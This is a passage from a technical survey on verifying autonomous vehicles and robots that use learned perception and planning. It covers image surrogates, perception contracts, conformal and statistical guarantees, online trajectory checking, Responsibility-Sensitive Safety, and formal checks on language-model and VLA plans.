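No controller could avoid most of the crashes in the 3,464 unsafe greyscale cells. States closer to the obstacle than the stopping distance under full braking, v²/15.86, make up 31.5% of the grid's area, or about 32% under the benchmark's own equations.

A cell counts as unsafe if any state in it fails, so unavoidable crashes account for roughly 3,300 cells. The network's braking accounts for only the remaining 150 or so, about 1.5% of the grid. If those 150 cells are spread evenly over all speeds, the network needs about 0.9 m more than the shortest possible stopping distance. The car that starts 30 m away at 20 m/s has more than 4 m to spare, so it is probably in a cell that the procedure proved safe, although the published totals don't give results for individual cells.

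### How close the surrogate is to the camera

These results apply to the surrogate's images. The greyscale GAN has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody knows what weather or lighting that range represents. The colour proofs cover every height of the sun in one simulated town, but not rain or a different vehicle ahead, because the surrogate has no latent for either.

No formal guarantee connects either surrogate to a real camera, so Akinwande and colleagues rely on measures of fidelity. They argue that the more accurately a surrogate reproduces images not used in training, the more informative a proof is about the real system. One measure is the root-mean-square error, a typical difference in pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

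| Surrogate | Brightness error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, greyscale GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, colour GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour world model | 0.118 | 0.823 |
| Taxiing, simplified GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, world model of the same size | 0.032 | 0.904 |

The only benchmark in which every cell was decided therefore uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the braking GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure.

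The braking comparison gives the world model an advantage. The test images come from the same set of simulator runs as the world model's training images, while the GANs' training images are unpublished and may have looked different. The colour world model also received the true height of the sun for each test image, which the GANs did not. The taxiing comparison is fairer, because both surrogates were trained on images from the same collection, and the GAN's training images included the test images. The world model is still better there, but by much less.

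A more serious objection is that similar images don't necessarily produce similar driving. Geng and colleagues tested this by running the control loop once with the simulator's images and once with the surrogate's, then measuring how far the two runs drifted apart. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, a deterministic model trained only on images had about a twentieth of the GAN's mean squared image error, but its runs still drifted by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 3.52% for the GAN. In their braking task, the deterministic model had less than a third of the GAN's image error and almost exactly the same drift.

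They then added a penalty during training for any difference in the controller's command. In the hill task, the drift fell to 0.07%, even though the image error rose slightly. In the braking task, the drift fell only from 5.28% to 4.45%. Comparing commands is a better test than comparing pixels, but it ties the surrogate to one controller. With a very large penalty, the images became up to 11 times less accurate while the runs stayed close, because the model had learned what that controller responds to rather than what the camera records.

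These measures are also averages, whereas a proof of safety depends on the worst case. If a surrogate is accurate on 2,486 test images but leaves out the glare in one more, the average barely changes, but that glare may make the network overestimate the distance. Recall is closer to what a proof requires, because it measures whether the surrogate can produce something near each real image.

A verifier could in principle close the remaining gap by also proving the property for every image near a generated one, but the gap is currently too wide. An error of 0.118 is about 30 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and proofs that a network tolerates changes to every pixel work at a useful scale only up to about 2 steps.

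The "real" images in all these comparisons also come from simulators, so how much they differ from actual camera images is unknown. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems. This is a good reason to use surrogates to find faults, but a proof requires that a system with no failures in the surrogate also has none on the road.

### Assuming a limit on the error

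A perception contract avoids modelling images altogether. Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and others developed the idea for lane-keeping in simulated cars and farm robots. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set of permitted estimates. It refers to a set R of states that the system should never leave and a set E of environments, and it has to meet two conditions:

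- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment in E, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: if the system is in R and the estimate is anywhere in M(x), the next state is also in R.

Correctness involves only the controller and the equations of motion, so engineers can prove it with standard control-system methods. The vision network can be any size because it does not appear in this part of the proof.

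A simplified version of the braking car shows how this works. Suppose it travels at no more than 20 m/s and brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is 30 m or less. From 20 m/s it needs 25.7 m to stop, and it can travel 1 m between two images. It will stop in time if it brakes at every true distance up to 26.8 m. The contract is therefore

M(d) = all estimates up to 30 m, if d is 26.8 m or less

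M(d) = all estimates, if d is more than 26.8 m

R is the set of states from which full braking still avoids a crash. Above 26.8 m, any command leaves the car in R, and below that distance the contract guarantees full braking.

A uniform limit of 3.2 m on the error would also guarantee safety, but it is much stricter. If the car is 10 m away and the network estimates 25 m, the estimate breaks the uniform limit even though the car brakes correctly. Mitra and colleagues note more generally that a single error limit works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary, so they represent contracts as decision trees, logical formulas or small networks.

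Engineers can also derive the contract from the safety requirement. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that replaces the camera and network with a component that can return any estimate. It then computes the weakest condition on sequences of estimates that keeps the system safe, whichever network produces them.

Conformance is the part nobody can prove, because it compares the estimated distance with the true distance, which isn't in the image. Engineers check it on images with known distances, from a simulator or an instrumented test track. If the contract fails on some images, they can look for a different contract or exclude some conditions. For example, they might start with all lighting conditions, remove those in which the contract fails, and repeat until it holds in the rest.

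Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied this approach to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates, using models with 6 and 12 state variables. They identified conditions under which both systems are safe, and others, such as a low sun, that could make them unsafe. The result combines a proof about the control loop with test evidence about the network, and the proof applies only where the contract holds.

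A car on the road can't check directly whether an estimate is in M(d), because the true distance d is unknown. It can instead invert the contract to bound the true distance from the estimate. Under the contract above, an estimate of 31 m implies that the true distance is more than 26.8 m. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses this kind of inversion to correct estimates during operation. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead trains a model that gives an error bound for each estimate, so that the controller can allow for the error.

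Contracts are easier to test than surrogates. A single image taken at 26 m that produces an estimate of 31 m refutes the braking contract, and a test car with an accurate distance sensor could compare thousands of estimates with the true distance in an hour. For a surrogate, nobody has established how small the image error must be for a proof to carry over to the real system. But a surrogate can show which images cause a failure, which a contract can't do because it contains no images.

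Engineers could also combine the two approaches by measuring how much the command changes when real images replace those from the surrogate, and then proving the loop safe with that much extra error in every command. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, the average difference was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car in the running example always braked that much too weakly, it would need about 0.4 m more to stop from 20 m/s, well within its 4.8 m margin. But the proof would need the largest difference over all images the camera could deliver, and testing covers only a sample of them.

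## What do statistical guarantees add, and what do they assume?

Test runs can support the claim that the perception error on the next run will stay below a stated bound with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance of failure, such as 1%. This is weaker than establishing the largest possible error, which test runs cannot do, but it can replace the part of a perception contract that nobody can prove.

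### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes such a bound from measured errors, whatever the network and whatever the distribution of the errors. Split conformal prediction, the usual version, keeps the data for the bound separate from the data that trained the network. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the network does badly, such as the gap between the estimated and the true distance.
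2. Record the score in n new cases, called the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score in position k as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.01, k is 99, so the bound is the highest score. If each of the 100 scores, including the next case's, is equally likely to be the highest, the next case's score exceeds the bound with probability 1/100. With fewer than 99 calibration scores, k would be larger than the number of scores, and the method gives no finite bound.

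The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when the cases are independent and come from the same conditions, but not when, for example, ninety-nine images come from dry afternoons and one comes from a wet night.

The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. The highest of 99 scores may happen to be low, and there is a 5% chance (0.97^99) that it covers less than 97% of future cases. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the actual calibration set with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence that the highest score covers at least 99% of future cases, an engineer needs 299 scores instead of 99.

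### From one image to a whole run

A run of the braking benchmark can last 238 steps, and an error at any step could matter. Suppose a bound holds with probability 99% at each step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is 238 × 0.01 = 2.38. Every probability is at most 1, so this gives no guarantee for the whole run. If failures at different steps were independent, the bound would hold throughout only 9% of 238-step runs.

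To keep the total risk at 1%, the engineer must limit the risk α at each of the 238 steps to 0.01/238, or about 0.000042. A finite bound at that risk requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration scores, which is 23,799. Each run supplies one score per step, so the engineer needs at least 23,799 runs.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division of the risk. Each run's score is its largest error at any step. Separate runs can be independent even though images within a run resemble one another, so 99 runs are enough for a total risk of 1%. However, the worst moment sets the bound for the whole run. If the estimate can be 3 m off at a distance of 60 m but only 0.3 m off at 10 m, the proof has to allow for 3 m at both distances.

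### Joining the bound to a proof

The perception contract for the simplified braking car requires the distance estimate to be at most 30 m whenever the true distance is 26.8 m or less. If the highest estimate at those distances across 99 runs is 29.4 m, the next run satisfies the contract with probability at least 99%. The proof about the control loop shows that the car stops in time whenever the contract is satisfied, so the car stops in time on that run with probability at least 99%.

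Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They compute a conformal bound on the perception error, then run a worst-case reachability analysis that covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including sequences that never occurred in a test. A run can leave the computed sets only if the error exceeds the bound at some step, which happens with probability at most α.

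They also let the bound vary with the state by dividing the states into regions and computing a bound for each. They split α among the regions, so the union bound sums over a few regions instead of every time step.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. The target was a 95% guarantee over 90 steps. They used 500 of the 4,000 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to check them. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the 90 steps would have required at least 1,799 runs to compute the bounds, more than the 1,500 available. Dividing it equally among seven regions requires only 139.

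With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied over time, and the error bounds held in 95.2% of the test runs. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48. On a model racing car with a laser scanner, the sets were only 0.5% smaller, and the proved clearance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 cm.

Geng, Waite and colleagues trained the network on sharp Mountain Car images, then applied the same blur to the images in the calibration and test runs. The result therefore doesn't show what happens if conditions change after calibration, although they present it as a test under changed conditions.

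The same calculation could link a perception surrogate to a real camera. The score would be the largest gap between the car's path with real images and its path with generated ones. Geng, Li and colleagues leave this to future work for their deterministic world models.

### Measured error rates as transition probabilities

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to reach an error state. The system has to be a Markov chain, a list of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. To build the chain, engineers collect images with known states and count how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. This table of counts is a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities:

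P(s to s′) = sum of P(estimate y in state s), over every y whose command moves the system from s to s′

The network enters the model only through this table, so its size doesn't matter.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. The paper divides the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The error state covers any position more than 8 m from the centre line and any heading more than 35° off.

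TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate chain for each kind of lighting, and a third from the pooled data. The table shows the probability of an error within 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing along it.

| Lighting (20 steps each) | Probability of error |
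|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and little more than half the true figure for dark ones, even though the data included both.

Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. If the chance of an error in each block of 20 steps is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each block in a state from which the same limit applies, the chance of an error over m blocks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For any mixture of bright and dark conditions, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, so the bound reaches 97% after ten blocks. For bright conditions alone and a good enough starting state, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten blocks is under 10%.

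They advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the states are so coarse. Mitra and colleagues describe an earlier TaxiNet study that computed confidence intervals for the measured rates. These intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for images from the wrong conditions.

The chain also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state and lighting, not on earlier estimates. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1% of images. In the chain, ten misses in a row, which span half a second at 20 Hz, have a probability of 10^−20. If low sun causes the misses, it probably affects all ten images, and the true probability could be close to 1%. The computed risk can therefore be far too low for failures that need several bad estimates in a row.

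### Sets drawn around simulated runs

Sampling-based reachability needs no equations of motion. Engineers simulate the system from random starting states and draw a set around the results. If they record the final gap to the obstacle in 199 independent runs, the gap in the next independent run will lie between the smallest and largest recorded gaps with probability 198/200, or 99%. For more complicated shapes, they can draw the set using one group of runs and count how many runs in a second group fall outside it.

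*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with worst-case analysis. The method uses conformal prediction to bound the unknown motion at each step, then checks that the system stays safe for every motion within the bounds.

A reachable set estimated from sampled runs can contain the next run with high probability and still miss dangerous states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that such a set need not be close to the full reachable set. For example, a set drawn around a million random ACAS Xu encounters would probably leave out the rarest collisions that Bak and Tran's backward search found.

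SobolBox, the sampling tool in the network verification competition, had a similar problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues credited it with 1,122 proofs in the regular track and recorded 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. When they also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property, 382 of the proofs counted as errors. SobolBox also doesn't give a probability that its answers are correct.

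### How much data a rare failure needs

Engineers can also skip the sets and count failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for the probability that a system is safe after k failures in N independent runs. The case with no failures is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

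(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a crash, an engineer can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1%. That is still a poor result for a car. If a driver needs the system ten times a day, a 1% crash rate means a crash every ten days on average.

If the target is at most one failure per billion hours, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars running day and night would need 3.4 years. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the network is updated, it is hard to count the hours driven with the old version as evidence for the new one.

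Conformal prediction has the same limit, since an α of one in a billion requires 999,999,999 calibration runs. Adding a proof about the control loop doesn't remove the limit, because the combined guarantee is no stronger than the statistical bound on the perception error.

### When the controller changes the data

In a closed loop, the controller affects which images the camera takes. Suppose engineers calibrate an error bound using a car that starts braking 45 m from the obstacle, find that the errors are small, and change the controller to brake at 30 m. The car now travels faster at close range than it did in the calibration runs. If motion blur increases the error, the old bound may fail.

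*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a conformal threshold is valid only for the controller that produced the calibration data. Using the bound can therefore invalidate it, because a controller that keeps extra distance to allow for the bound is not the one that produced the data. Other road users may also react differently to the new controller, a change that *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls an endogenous distribution shift.

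The simplest fix is to recalibrate with the final controller, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* does. This requires new runs after every change, from the same starting conditions as in actual use.

Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old data by giving each calibration case a weight equal to its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. If 10% of the calibration runs were in the dark and 50% of future runs will be, each dark run gets a weight of 5 and each bright run about 0.56. Nobody knows these ratios for whole images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that they are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has held back practical use. Weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the data, such as snow.

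Robust methods enlarge the bound instead. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* adds an offset that limits how far a change of controller can shift the scores. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) computes a bound for each region of states and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the prediction error can change from one state to another. Both need an assumption about how the error behaves outside the data. With a camera, for example, glare could make the error jump within a few centimetres of travel.

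Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the bound during operation. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) notes that it works under unknown, changing conditions without exchangeability. After each step it updates the risk level a that sets the next bound:

a(next) = a + γ · (α − m)

In this formula, m is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A failure lowers a, which widens the next bound. The guarantee covers only the long-run share of failures. With α at 1%, two or three failures in 238 steps would be normal, and they could all come just before impact. The method also needs the true distance after each step, which the car's camera doesn't supply. Because the bound changes during the run, a reachability proof that assumed a fixed bound may no longer apply.

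### Whether this counts as formal verification

Researchers differ on whether "formal verification" includes statistical guarantees. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses the term for a conformal check on randomly generated runs. The case for this usage is that conformal coverage is a proven theorem, holds for finite samples, and applies to networks too large for any verifier. Mitra and colleagues also include probabilistic and statistical guarantees in their survey of formal verification.

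Developers of network verifiers tend to be stricter. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's developers write that its conformal option gives "only probabilistic guarantees". Kaulen and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds, and a sample of successful runs can't provide that proof.

If formal verification means a proof for every case a model allows, probabilistic model checking qualifies, because it proves a statement about every run of the Markov chain, weighted by probability. A conformal check on sampled runs does not qualify, because it allows some runs to fail without identifying them. The combined method contains a formal proof with a statistical premise, and engineers can report the two separately. For the simplified braking car, the proof covers every distance error up to 3.2 m, and engineers use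 test data to estimate how often the error stays within that limit. If new data from wet roads at night show larger errors, the proof is still correct, but engineers have to revise the probability that the error stays within 3.2 m.

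## Which properties of a planning model can be proved?

The braking network makes one decision, how hard to brake. A planner chooses among manoeuvres such as changing lane, waiting or driving around an obstacle, and the outcome depends on what other people do in the meantime. Several kinds of learned model take part in planning:

- A learned policy takes the current state and returns the next action, such as "turn left".
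- A motion planner returns a trajectory, which gives a position and speed for each moment of the next few seconds.
- A prediction model estimates where other road users will go, and the motion planner relies on its estimates.
- A language model can return a plan in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot commands.

Engineers can try to verify the planner in advance for every input, which requires a network small enough to analyse. Or they can leave the planner unverified and check each plan before the machine carries it out. The check works for a planner of any size because it examines only the plan, but it has to finish within the planning cycle.

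### Verifying a policy in advance

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate properties of a single decision from properties of a whole run. Their example of a single decision is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The policy gives a score to each of three actions, y0 for forward, y1 for left and y2 for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The property is

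max(y1, y2) > y0

for every sensor reading within a stated noise range. Ordinary network verifiers can prove this. As with the braking command, the proof covers one decision and not the whole run, in which the robot could still turn left and right by turns for ever.

Model checking can prove properties of whole runs. Like the proof about the taxiing aircraft, it divides the possible states into cells and lists, for each cell, every cell that could come next. Two further steps bring in the rule:

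1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a small table that keeps track of how much of the rule the run has met so far.
2. Pair every cell with every entry in the table, and search the pairs for a path that breaks the rule.

If no such path exists, the rule holds for every run, however long. But the number of pairs to search grows quickly with the number of variables. The braking benchmark has 10,000 cells. A rule that the car must wait two seconds after stopping needs a counter from 0 to 40 at 20 Hz, which makes 410,000 pairs of a cell and a counter value. That many are easy to search, but a second vehicle with its own distance and speed raises the number to 4.1 billion, and a third vehicle raises it to 41 trillion. Marzari and colleagues conclude that this approach is intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons.

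By 2026, researchers had analysed only small policies over whole runs. Examples are the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, and the ARCH-COMP controllers, which have at most 12 inputs.

### Checking each trajectory

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, treat a trajectory as safe if the space the car might occupy never overlaps the space that other road users might occupy. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, combine this test with a fallback. Each planning cycle has five steps:

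1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. For each moment of the next few seconds, the checker encloses every place that each other road user could reach legally, given limits on speed and acceleration.
3. The checker finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still avoid all those places by braking or swerving.
4. From that point, it computes a fail-safe trajectory. This must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still out of the way.
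5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car follows the new trajectory. If not, it keeps to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle it already has a verified fail-safe trajectory, so it stays safe even if the new plan fails the check.

Suppose the car in the running example is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a vehicle moving at 15 m/s, and the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s for three seconds. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 14.1 m, and the car would hit it after 2.2 seconds. The full plan is therefore unsafe, but the car needs only 25.2 m to stop, so it can follow the plan for 0.94 seconds and still stop in time if its brakes respond at once. Because the planner produces a new plan every 50 ms, the car can safely begin this one. The method can therefore allow for every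 legal behaviour without making the car brake all the time.

Pek and Althoff built the checker into a BMW and ran 127 driving experiments. In the three they describe in detail, the check took 13, 23 and 26 ms. On recorded city traffic, predicting the other road users took 20.1 ms on average and computing the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1 ms. Together these averages fit into a 50 ms planning cycle, but they are not worst-case bounds. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that checking time varies greatly with the number of road users nearby. Their checker produces a coarse, cautious result first and refines it if time remains.

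In one experiment, Pek and Althoff replaced the planner with one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, and the car still stopped before a foam obstacle. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in recorded traffic for a planner that ignored other road users.

Pek and Althoff tested how often the checker would interfere by applying it to recordings of people driving through Munich's afternoon traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 98.36% of 6,157 situations and rejected the other 101. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of those rejections correct, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the checker lacked the right-of-way rules and took account of vehicles that would have had to give way.

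The proof assumes that the vision system detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the check cannot catch that system's errors. The checker also needs separate sets for hidden areas, because a car could emerge from behind a parked lorry. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between comfort and caution. Gentler emergency braking takes longer, so the checker has to predict further ahead, which makes the sets larger and leads it to reject more plans. The paper uses a deceleration of 4 m/s², at which a car takes five seconds to stop from 20 m/s.

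A planner can also compute such sets while it searches for a trajectory. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a model racing car and reduced safety violations in simulation by over 99%.

### Traffic rules as formulas

A collision check doesn't cover rules such as speed limits. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G(p) means that p is true at every moment, and F(p) means that p is true at some moment. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write the German rule on safe distances as

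G( precedes(other, car) → keeps_safe_distance(car, other) )

In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead of the car, the car keeps a safe distance from it. German law requires a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A checker needs a number, so the formula uses

safe distance = v · t + v² / (2a) − w² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its strongest braking. The speed of the vehicle ahead is w, and b is its strongest braking. If that vehicle is stationary, w is zero and the formula gives the stopping distance from the braking example.

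Mission rules have the same form. F(at_depot) means the vehicle reaches the depot at some point, and F(G(stopped)) means it eventually stops and stays stopped.

Two correctly written rules can still conflict. Lin and colleagues describe a car approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, too close to the vehicle ahead. The car could restore the safe distance only by braking sharply, but another German traffic rule forbids sharp braking without a reason. No trajectory satisfied both rules, so the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

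Writing the formulas also requires legal judgement. United Nations Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country they drive in, but those rules are written for people. A report on formalising part of the German road traffic act, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), raises the question of how engineers can show that a formula matches a legal expert's interpretation. A verifier can't establish this match, because it takes the formula as given.

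### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define a safe distance, require a car to respond in a set way when the distance is too short, and assign blame for a collision to whoever failed to respond. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the distance between two cars in the same lane as

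d_min = v · ρ + a · ρ² / 2 + (v + a · ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at v and the front car at w. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than c.

Suppose the car in the running example approaches a stationary obstacle with v = 20 m/s, b = 7.93 m/s² and a = 2 m/s². The safe distance is 26.5 m if the response time is 50 ms and 38.1 m if it is 500 ms. At 30 m from the obstacle, the car satisfies the rule with the shorter response time, but with the longer one it should already be braking.

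The proof that this distance is sufficient is short enough to do by hand. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car comes to rest, so only those two moments need to be checked. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the result formally with a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would stop behind it if both braked.

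RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness because it covers only legal behaviour by others, although their prediction method can consider a wider set of behaviours for a road user who has already broken a rule.

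### Plans from language models

A language model can propose a sensible manoeuvre in an unusual situation, but it can also propose one that the car can't carry out. Lin and colleagues combine a language model with the trajectory checks described above. Their software describes the traffic in words, and the language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". It chooses from four speed actions and three lane actions, and the researchers wrote a formula for each in advance. The software then computes which states the car can reach while satisfying the pair's formulas and avoiding the other vehicles. If the car can't reach any such state at some moment, the software rejects the pair and tries the next.

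This test is sound only for rejecting actions. The software computes an enclosure of the reachable states, so an empty enclosure proves that no safe trajectory exists. A non-empty enclosure doesn't prove that one exists, because it may contain only states that the car can't reach. The safety guarantee therefore comes from a separate fail-safe trajectory, as in Pek and Althoff's method.

The check took 33 ms on average, while a small local language model took 0.67 seconds and GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds. Even checking all 12 pairs of actions took less time than running either model. The language model thus adds a preference among the available actions, but the car doesn't need it to find a safe one.

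Lin and colleagues also ran the system in a highway simulator, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings, and compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal checks. The table gives the range over the three settings.

| System | Runs without a collision | Share of steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – |
| Checked against the most likely motion of others | 73–83% | 7% |
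| Checked against all possible motions of others | 100% | 4–8% |
| Checked against all possible motions and three traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

The traffic rules also reduced the distance covered, from 114 m to 86 m in the lightest traffic. This is partly because most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake before it could comply.

The plans of a household robot or a software agent can involve almost anything, so a fixed list of actions doesn't suit them. Several projects therefore use a language model to translate the plan as well. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model turns a written plan into a list of states and transitions, and the requirements into temporal logic. NuSMV, a standard model checker, then checks whether the plan meets the requirements. *U-Define* (2026) automatically translates constraints that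 users write in ordinary language, and uses a language model to evaluate plans alongside the formal checks.

This introduces a second source of error. Suppose the instruction is "Wait until the crossing is clear, then drive over it", and the plan is to drive over at once. The plan is wrong, and a correct rule would expose it:

G( on_crossing → crossing_clear )

But if the language model translates the instruction as F(crossing_clear) and F(across), the formula doesn't specify the order of events, so the bad plan passes as long as the crossing becomes clear later. A translation error can also make a good plan fail, for example by omitting an action's effect. In both cases, the model checker's answer is correct only for the translation.

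*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that verifying a model with the wrong preconditions and effects gives "false assurance", and that the gap between ordinary language and its formal translation remains open. Even a simple repair step can widen this gap. *LexiCon* (2025) checks plans by simulating them, and if the language model words an action incorrectly, the software replaces it with the valid action whose spelling is most similar. "Go to room 12" could become "go to room 1", and the check would then cover a plan the language model never produced.

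Lin and colleagues avoid translation errors by the language model because a person can review their seven formulas once. However, the check doesn't cover a request such as "drive faster", which affects only the ranking. *VerifyLLM* (2025) instead gives the temporal-logic formulas to a language model that reviews the plan. This may improve plans, but the model's review doesn't prove that they satisfy the formulas.

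### Vision-language-action and end-to-end models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a trajectory or steering commands, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) does much the same for robots. As of 2026, nobody appears to have proved a property of a whole model of either kind. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) say in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that VLAs are "far beyond the reach" of existing verifiers. Part of the problem is size, but a property of the whole model would also have to specify which images show an obstacle.

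Corsi and colleagues instead verify a small network that makes the final decision. The large model passes it between 12 and 128 numbers, depending on the task, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines these with readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. The property they check is that it never chooses an unsafe action for given sensor readings, whatever numbers the large model sends, so the proof doesn't depend on the large model's interpretation and predictions being correct.

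For an indoor robot using SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's input space in about 45 minutes. The certificate is statistical and covers only single actions. It gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe, but a robot could spend more than 0.5% of its time in that unsafe part.

Outside the certified region, the robot checks its actions as it runs and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, these checks reduced the share of the SmolVLA robot's runs with violations from 2.7% to zero, but also reduced its success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot with a different large model completed 18 runs without a collision. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

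Two other approaches to VLAs use training or learned checks, which may reduce accidents but do not provide a proof. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes SafeVLA, which trains a model to keep a running total of hazardous behaviour below a threshold. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses the word "verification" for a learned model that filters out bad actions before the robot performs them.

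Pek and Althoff's method could also check the trajectories of an end-to-end driving model. The checker would need the positions of other road users from a separate perception system, because a trajectory doesn't include them.

### Other people and ordinary language

A verifier can prove that a prediction network's output stays within certain limits, but not that a pedestrian will do what the network predicts. Set-based checking does not need the prediction to be right, because it covers everything the pedestrian could legally do. In the highway simulator, the same system had collisions when it relied on the most likely motion instead.

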